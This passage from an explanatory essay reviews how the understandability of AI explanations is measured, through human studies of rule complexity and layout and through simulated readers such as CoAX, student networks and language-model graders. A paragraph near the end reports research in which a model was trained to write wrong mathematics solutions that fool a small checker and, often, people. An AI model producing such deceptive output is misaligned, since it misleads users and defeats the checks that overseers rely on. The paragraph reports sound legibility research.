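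Lage and colleagues repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and two more tasks: working out a recommendation from the rules, and saying whether altering the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 people. The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer.

| Change | Narayanan, food | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, food | Lage, medicine |
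|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new term | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Leaving the new terms unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new term added more time than a new line in all four columns, while repetition made no significant difference in the second study. The ranking was the same for all three tasks. This is useful to anyone designing a rule set, because earlier researchers had worked to reduce the overlap between rules, which seems to matter least.

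The changes had little effect on accuracy, probably because both teams told people to put accuracy ahead of speed. In the medical version of the first study, people were slightly more accurate with more new terms. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully. Satisfaction mostly fell as explanations became more complex. In the first study, each extra line lowered satisfaction ratings by nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In the second, each new term added about 0.2 points to the difficulty rating on a five-point scale, and each extra line added 0.05.

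These figures let us compare the time added by a new term with the time added by an extra line. In the first study, a new term took as long as 2.2 extra lines in the food version and 1.4 in the medical version. In the second, the ratios were 5.8 and 5.2. The comparison is rough, because different people did the length and term experiments, and readers may be able to skip an irrelevant line but not a term they need. Even so, the ratio varies by a factor of about four, although the explanations had the same form and largely the same researchers ran both studies. A fixed ratio between trees and points tables would therefore be surprising.

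### Named and familiar chunks

People were faster when the terms had no names, although both teams had expected names to save time because a name is shorter than the list it replaces. One reason is that each definition adds a line. With three terms on average, the extra lines would account for about 11 seconds of the 15-second difference in the first study's food version, but less than half of the difference in the second study, where each line added much less time. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may also make the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones.

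This result doesn't contradict Miller, because "CIA" helps a reader who already knows it, and nobody had ever used "windy" to mean "checking the news or coughing". The participants had to put effort into learning new chunks and didn't have time to benefit from them. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate terms that people recognised sometimes made them faster, and they recommend testing whether the extra time disappears when terms are familiar or appear more often. Bank staff who learned a name for Rule B's check could reuse it many times, but a customer who reads one letter could not.

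### Grouped and removed details

A designer can also group details without naming the group, or leave details out. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested both with 99 people, though the sizes they give for the four groups add up to 97. Participants saw two flowers with an explanation of why each had a scent, then judged six new flowers without an explanation. They did the same for mushrooms and cacti. They had to work from memory, unlike the people in the alien experiments.

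The full explanation included every step of the reasoning, for example that a flower had a scent because it had spiky leaves, needed water (because it lived in mud), and had a head larger than its leaves. The grouped version replaced "mud" with "water or mud", since both habitats led to the same conclusion. The shortened version left out the spiky leaves, because every flower in the set had them. Another version made both changes.

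People who saw explanations with grouped details were more accurate than those who saw full explanations, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. People who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw full explanations or ones that were only grouped. The researchers therefore attribute better understanding to grouping details and lower effort to removing them. But the overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the 15 people who saw explanations with details removed but not grouped did not differ significantly from the others in accuracy or speed. Confidence didn't change significantly either.

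Grouping may have helped because it gave people ready-made chunks. "Water or mud" is longer than "mud", so the grouped explanation would be more complex by a count of words or conditions, even though people did better with it.

Removing details is riskier because a detail is irrelevant only for a particular set of cases. If every current applicant meets condition 5, the bank can shorten Rule A to "at least two of the first four conditions" with perfect fidelity for those applicants. But the shorter rule will be wrong about any later applicant who fails condition 5 and meets exactly two of the others.

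### The same rules in another layout

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed only the appearance of an explanation. They recruited 338 people to answer questions about 18 rules for predicting the risk of a disease. One group saw the rules as ordinary text. The others saw them in a table with a column for each feature, so all the conditions on calcium, for example, lined up. The table cells contained words, small coloured graphics or both.

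In the first task, people had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a given description. They needed just over 40 seconds per question with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with any of the tables. In the second task, they worked backwards from a prediction to the most common value of a feature, and the tables saved 7 to 11 seconds. Accuracy was about the same for every layout. Graphics saved about a second compared with words in the first task and four seconds in the second.

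All the groups saw the same rules, features and conditions, so if a chunk is a unit of the explanation, they all saw the same number of chunks. Yet lining up the features nearly halved the time for the first task. One reasonable explanation is that the table changes what people see as a unit. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, describes a visual chunk as a collection of features that belong to the same perceptual group, and a column is such a group. If so, an analyst counting chunks needs to see the finished page as well as the rules.

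The best layout also seems to depend on the question. Tables did best in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, but *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a longer version of the paper, also mentions an experiment that favoured trees over tables for decision support, and one in which structured text beat both when people had to find the conditions that matched an action.

### Features that mean something

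Yuan and colleagues first used real features, such as age and body mass index, in rules about diabetes. In a pilot, people guessed the answers from general knowledge and hardly looked at the rules. The researchers therefore renamed the features after minerals and made the disease hypothetical, which let them test the layouts fairly.

A bank can't do this, because its customers need to recognise the features to act on them. A customer can act on "income above €20,000", but would need a page of statistics to understand "third component above 0.4". If we counted in the reader's chunks, we would have to include that page for the customer but not for the analyst who invented the component.

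Replacing obscure features with familiar ones can make an explanation easier to understand, but the reader may not know how the familiar features were calculated. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor tried to explain predictions of mortgage default with the "five Cs" of credit: character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle (the state of the economy). For each C, they multiplied the values of related features by correlation coefficients and added the results. A loan officer knows what "capacity" means, but would probably not guess how the researchers calculated its value. The explanation has only five parts because each part summarises a calculation that the reader doesn't see.

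### A score that counts chunks

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor used this example to introduce a score in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. They call it model-agnostic:

$$E = \frac{w_1}{N_{\text{in}}} + \frac{w_2}{N_{\text{out}}} + w_3(1 - I)$$

Here *N*ᵢₙ is the number of chunks that go into the model, *N*ₒᵤₜ is the number in the explanation, and *I* is the strength of interaction between chunks, from 0 to 1. The three weights add up to 1, and each is one third unless the user changes it. A model with one input chunk, one output chunk and no interaction gets the maximum score of 1.

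In the mortgage example, a model with 30 original features scored 0.17. Restricting it to seven features chosen with expert knowledge raised the score to 0.25, and presenting the result as the five Cs raised it to 0.27. The researchers treated each feature or C as one chunk. They did not test the explanations on people, so there is no evidence that one scoring 0.27 is easier to understand than one scoring 0.17.

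Under this formula, a linear model with 1,000 features and no interaction scores 0.33, because the interaction term alone contributes a third. That is higher than the score of the explanation with five Cs, even though nobody could take in 1,000 weights. The chunk terms hardly change once the numbers are large. Going from one input to two lowers the score by 0.17, while going from 30 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.01.

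The loan rules show how much depends on the definition of a chunk. For *I*, the table uses the interaction strengths calculated earlier for conditions that half of applicants meet, 0.30 for Rule A and 0.50 for Rule B. (Islam and colleagues used a different measure of interaction, so their software might give somewhat different scores.)

| Rule, as the reader sees it | Chunks in the explanation | Score |
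|---|---|---|
| Rule A, one familiar idea | 1 | 0.63 |
| Rule A, five conditions | 5 | 0.37 |
| Rule A, ten if-then rules | 10 | 0.33 |
| Rule B, one familiar check | 1 | 0.61 |
| Rule B, three conditions | 3 | 0.39 |

Rule A scores better if the reader knows both rules as single ideas, and Rule B scores better if the reader sees separate conditions. If some readers see each rule as one idea and others see it as several conditions, either rule can score much better than the other, and the formula can't determine which count is right.

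The claim to be model-agnostic holds for the inputs and the interaction, which an analyst can measure for any model. But *N*ₒᵤₜ depends on the form of the explanation. When the explanation is a list of features, one chunk per feature is a natural choice. In a tree, a chunk could be a test, a leaf or a whole path, and the formula doesn't specify which. The researchers also argue that SHAP could not raise the score of the model with 30 features, because it doesn't reduce the number of chunks. By the same reasoning, a better layout couldn't raise the score, even though the tables saved people a lot of time.

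Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021) later described chunks as "individual pieces of information" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*. They also called it an open challenge to measure how well people comprehend an explanation.

### Who decides what a chunk is

In all these studies, the researchers chose the units themselves. Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues counted defined terms, while Islam and colleagues counted features. This is fine for comparing two versions of one explanation, as long as the definition of a unit stays the same. But a researcher who wants to show that a new kind of explanation is easy to understand can choose large units and report a small number of them.

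A definition based on the reader would be less arbitrary. The commentary on Cowan's article describes chunks as collections of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with other chunks. These associations are in the reader's memory, so an analyst can't find them by inspecting the explanation.

Psychologists can find people's chunks by watching them work. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon asked chess players to rebuild a position after seeing it briefly. They treated pauses longer than two seconds as boundaries between chunks. The strongest player remembered positions from real games far better than the others, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Expertise had given him larger chunks, but only for arrangements that made sense in chess.

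A bank could test its explanations in a similar way, by showing customers Rule A for a few seconds and asking them to write it down. Someone who writes "any three" has stored one idea, while someone who writes out combinations until memory fails has stored several. But this reveals the chunks only after the test. If the bank counts chunks by how much people remember, it can't then use the count to explain why they remembered that much.

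Counting chunks becomes useful if the chunks found in one test predict how people will do in another. Suppose most customers treat "at least three of five" as one idea. The bank could count "at least four of seven" as one idea too, and check whether customers handle it equally well. If they do, the bank has learned something about rules of this form without testing each one. To compare these rules with trees, it would also have to find out what customers treat as a unit in a tree, and whether that unit takes as much effort as "at least three of five".

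## Can a simulated reader stand in for people?

A bank that wants to know whether its customers treat "at least three of five" as one idea has to test them, and test them again for each new form of explanation. A simulated reader would save most of this work. It is a program that receives an explanation and then takes the same kind of test as a person, such as predicting which applicants will get a loan. If one program could read trees, points tables and paragraphs, its results would put them all on one scale without anyone having to count chunks.

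### Interpretability relative to a target model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, proposed a very general version of this idea. They choose a "target model", which may be a person or a program, and measure its error on a task before and after it receives some information. The procedure that supplies the information is δ-interpretable if

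$$\text{error after} \le \delta \times \text{error before}$$

A δ of 0 means that no errors remain, and a δ above 1 means that the information increased errors. The target has to stay in its own model class, so a linear model can use information about its weights but not about interactions between features.

In one example, the target is an engineer at a semiconductor factory. He saw a list of at most four rules learned from production data, found a problem with the gas flows and fixed it. The share of good wafers rose from 80% to 81%, so the share of faulty ones fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95. In another example, a linear model that predicts medical costs received 19 extra features, and δ was 0.925. δ depends on how many errors the reader was making to begin with, so the closeness of these two values hardly means that the rules and the extra features are about equally easy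 to understand. If the factory had started at 98% good wafers, the same gain of one point would have given a δ of 0.5.

Two rules show how much the choice of target matters. Rule A requires at least three of five conditions. Rule B requires condition 2 if condition 1 holds, and condition 3 otherwise. Suppose the target starts by approving everybody, which is wrong for half of all possible applicants under either rule. It then learns as much about the rule as its form can express.

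| Target model | Rule A: error left | Rule A: δ | Rule B: error left | Rule B: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 0% | 0 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| Tree with at most four leaves | 25% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

Rule A is more interpretable when the points table is the simulated reader, and Rule B when the small tree is. Dhurandhar and colleagues would accept this result, since they hold that interpretability "is not an absolute concept".

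A longer paper, *TIP* (2017), suggests that simple targets such as linear models could be seen as lower bounds on what people can handle. This is doubtful, because simple models are worse than people in some ways and better in others. A person can follow Rule B, which no points table can express, but a linear model with 81 weights never makes an arithmetic mistake.

### CoAX, a model of how people use attributions

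A more useful target would make the mistakes that people make. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built one for explanations that give each feature a share in the output. They began by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as good or bad from five measurements. Some explanations showed attributions, which count for or against a label. Others showed only how important each feature was, without a direction. The students used four strategies:

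- **Sensitive features:** settle on a few features that seem to matter in general, and ignore the rest.
- **Salient features:** look at the features marked as most important for this case, and recall earlier cases with similar values.
- **Attribution sum:** add up the evidence for and against each label.
- **Importance patterns:** ignore the measurements and look for patterns in the importance scores, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

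CoAX turns each strategy into a program. A virtual participant stores the cases it has seen and later compares a new case with them. Each stored case gets the weight

$$S = e^{-\alpha d} \times t^{-0.5}$$

where *d* is its distance from the new case, *t* is the time since the participant saw it, and α is how sharply the participant distinguishes between cases. A case from four times as long ago counts half as much. Cases that have faded below a threshold drop out. The probability of each label is then its share of the total weight.

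The strategies differ in which features go into the distance. For sensitive features, the program picks the few that best separate the remembered cases of the two labels. For salient features, it picks those with the highest importance scores in the current case. The attribution sum works differently:

$$P(\text{label 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\zeta \times \text{sum}}}$$

If three features contribute +3, −1 and −1, the sum is 1. A participant with a sensitivity ζ of 1 then has a 73% probability of choosing label 1, and one with a sensitivity of 3 has a 95% probability. When the explanation leaves out the directions, the program estimates them from cases in its memory with similar values.

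The researchers then recruited 335 people online and fitted a strategy and settings to each person's answers. Virtual participants with the same mix of strategies and settings closely matched the real groups' average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.988. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers fitted the settings to the same people whose averages the program reproduced.

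Fitting single decisions is a harder test. When people saw attributions, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of 73%, against 65% for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. But CoAX has more settings to adjust. On a standard score that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, it did slightly better than its rivals when people saw no explanation or only importance scores. When they saw attributions, it came third of four, scoring 25.7 against 21.3 for a small neural network, although the paper marks CoAX as the best fit in that condition.

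Even so, the fitted strategies can indicate whether people used the explanation, which a test score can't. When people saw importance scores, between 22% and 35% of sessions fitted the sensitive-features strategy, which doesn't use the explanation. A designer who knows this can try to make the explanation harder to overlook.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. As the number of features grows from one to nine, virtual participants without an explanation get worse at predicting the AI, while those with attributions get better. If this holds for people, a longer list of attributions would be easier to use than a shorter one. However, the program adds up visible attributions directly, and adding nine numbers is no harder for it than adding three, so it could hardly have predicted that people would become overloaded. The researchers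 call these results hypotheses and say that conclusive claims still need real participants.

CoAX covers importance scores and attributions but doesn't yet compare different forms of explanation. The researchers expect that rules and curves would each need changes to the program. CoAX also receives the numbers directly, so it can't detect a confusing layout.

### Trained student models

A simulated reader can also learn from explanations. *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares this to studying past university applications. A student who sees the committee's reasons as well as its decisions should become better at predicting future decisions. In the paper's experiments, the teacher is a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlights 10% of the words in a review.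 The student is another network that sees the highlights only during training, so an explanation can't score well by giving away the answer in the test. Revealing the label by highlighting the first tenth of a review for one label and the second tenth for the other didn't help the student.

The best highlights came from attention, which marks the words the teacher weighted most internally. After training on 1,000 examples with these highlights, one student agreed with the teacher on 93.9% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% after training without highlights. With highlights from LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one case, agreement was 91.3%. The ranking of the methods was fairly similar across students of different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that about three in four pairs of methods were in the same order for two students,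 on average.

The researchers then gave a similar task to 30 online workers. Each saw 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the teacher's output for 20 without them.

| Highlights | Average accuracy of the workers |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68% |
| Attention | 69% |
| Random words | 75% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether people would rank the methods as the networks did. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats the gap between the two results as a sign that the networks' and workers' tasks were too different. It recommends copying a particular human study and giving the program only what a participant would see. This recommendation is sensible, but with ten workers per group, the gap may be due to chance.

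A deeper problem is that a network can learn from explanations no person could read. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a list of all the teacher's internal weights would let a student copy the teacher perfectly. Such a list would get the top score. The researchers prevent this by using students of different designs and allowing only forms that people are thought to understand, such as highlighted words. Their test therefore ranks explanations within a form that people have already judged to be readable, but it can't show that the form is readable.

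### Language models as readers

A language model comes closest to being able to read every form of explanation, because it can read a tree written as text, a points table or a letter without special training. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models read explanations of text classifiers and then predict the classifiers' outputs. They write that such simulated readers don't replace studies with people but can show which studies are worth running.

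A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons for caution. It used test cases chosen so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A reader that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet language models that saw only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both led to an average score of 71.2%.

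One remedy is to replace the labels with names such as "Class_1", so the reader has to learn what each one means. But then an explanation that only revealed the hidden name, such as "surgeon", beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. People also take this kind of shortcut, as Yuan and colleagues found in their pilot with rules about diabetes. The simulated readers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better.

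Changing the question makes the shortcut harder. If a language model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say the same of penguins. The experimenter then asks the model about penguins and checks whether the reader was right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used GPT-4.1 as a reader that could decline to guess. For changed questions written by three language models, GPT-4.1 predicted 11 to 14 percentage points more of the answers correctly with the explanation than without it. Most of the gain came from guessing more often. When it guessed, its accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

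Two simulated readers can also disagree. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared the gains measured by a language model acting as judge with those measured by a trained student. For feature attributions turned into sentences with a template, the two readers' rankings were weakly or even negatively correlated. A bank comparing two such explanations could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable simulated readers.

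### Descriptions of neurons

Researchers use machine readers most heavily on the insides of neural networks, where there is far too much to test on people. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, wanted a description of every neuron, or basic unit, in a version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees texts that make a neuron active and writes a short description, such as "references to films".
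2. Another copy of GPT-4 sees only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word of other texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, the method covered 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that people preferred descriptions with high scores, but that GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting a neuron's activity from a description.

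The score favours broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a neuron that responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts. A description that leaves out the context can still score well, because predicting activity at every "stop" includes all the cases where the neuron does respond. The group prefers a simpler test called detection, in which the reader only predicts whether a passage activates the unit at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates the saving from detection and open models at about 150-fold.

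The best figures for agreement between simulated and human readers come from a test without written descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed readers five short texts, four of which activated the same entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and asked them to find the fifth. Across 56 entries, people found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each entry correlated with people's at 0.84, compared with 0.87 between two people who judged 40 of the entries.

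This suggests that the machine could replace one of the people, though the people were the researchers themselves, who know such entries better than most readers would. The four strongest language models also agreed more closely with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share habits that people lack, or the human scores may be noisier because people saw far fewer examples.

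A direct test of written descriptions can be small. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read descriptions of 50 entries and, for each entry, chose which of two similar texts would activate it. With the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows how a test for machines can go wrong without anyone noticing. In fuzzing, the reader sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words fit a description. The software that prepared one large collection of these tests marked an average of 3.6 words in passages where the marked words did not fit and 1.9 in passages where they did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number the software puts on the wrong passages, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions.

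The language models did not necessarily rely on the marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the marks provided no clues, the score of the one original model available for retesting hardly changed. But a high score on the old test was not evidence that a reader had used the description. Swapping in the wrong descriptions is a better check. On new texts without such clues, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with another unit's.

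### Grading the legibility of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers want to know whether people could follow it. One approach is to have a second language model grade the text. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published instructions for such a grader. It rates legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the answer. They checked the grader by deliberately damaging pieces of reasoning. This can show that scores fall when reasoning is damaged, but not that they match people's judgments about which of two undamaged texts is clearer. The grader also only rates the text, without testing whether a reader understood it.

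Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a performance test instead in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. As training went on, people with limited time also checked the solutions more accurately. They trained another version to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, and those fooled people more often too. So on this one task, changes that helped or fooled the small model tended to have the same effect on people.

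### Why a better reader may be a worse stand-in

The main arguments for simulated readers are their low cost, repeatability and range. A bank could test 500 versions of a letter overnight and show only the best three to customers. Two laboratories using the same program and the same test should get nearly the same score, which is rarely true of two groups of people. But the test can be repeated only while the program is available. Chen had to replace one of the original scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with another model because Google had retired it. Models that anyone can download and keep avoid this problem.

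Critics mainly object that the program isn't limited in the ways people are. Slack and colleagues' participants made more mistakes with a small neural network than with a decision tree. A program that can do the arithmetic scores 100% on both, so its scores don't show this difference. A strong language model would probably also follow Rule A without a mistake whether it was written as a 20-leaf tree, ten if-then rules or "at least three of five". As language models improve, they will follow more and more explanations without mistakes, including many that a bank's customers couldn't follow.

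Researchers can weaken a simulated reader, as CoAX does with fading memory and Kirchner and colleagues did with a small checker. But a weaker reader is useful only if it finds the same things hard as people do. A small language model may make mistakes in arithmetic that a customer would do easily, yet remember every line of a long table. Researchers need results from people to choose the right limits, and those results cover particular readers and forms of explanation. CoAX's settings come from online workers who looked at five features, so those settings may not suit a loan officer who has used the same points table for ten years.

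A simulated reader is model-agnostic in the sense that a language model can score any explanation it can take as input, whatever model the explanation describes. But the score depends on both the explanation and the reader, as in Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition, and another reader may rank the same explanations in the opposite order. Using the same program as the reader in every study would make scores comparable, much as a readability formula does for school texts, but it would not make them measures of what people understand.

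To find out how far it can trust the program between tests with customers, the bank could have 100 customers use several trees and several points tables, then check whether the program ranks the trees and tables in the same order as the customers' results. If it does, the bank can use the program to screen new trees and tables for similar customers. It should also give the program some mismatched explanations to check that its answers depend on their content. If the bank starts explaining its decisions in prose, or writing for auditors instead of customers, it will need to test people again.
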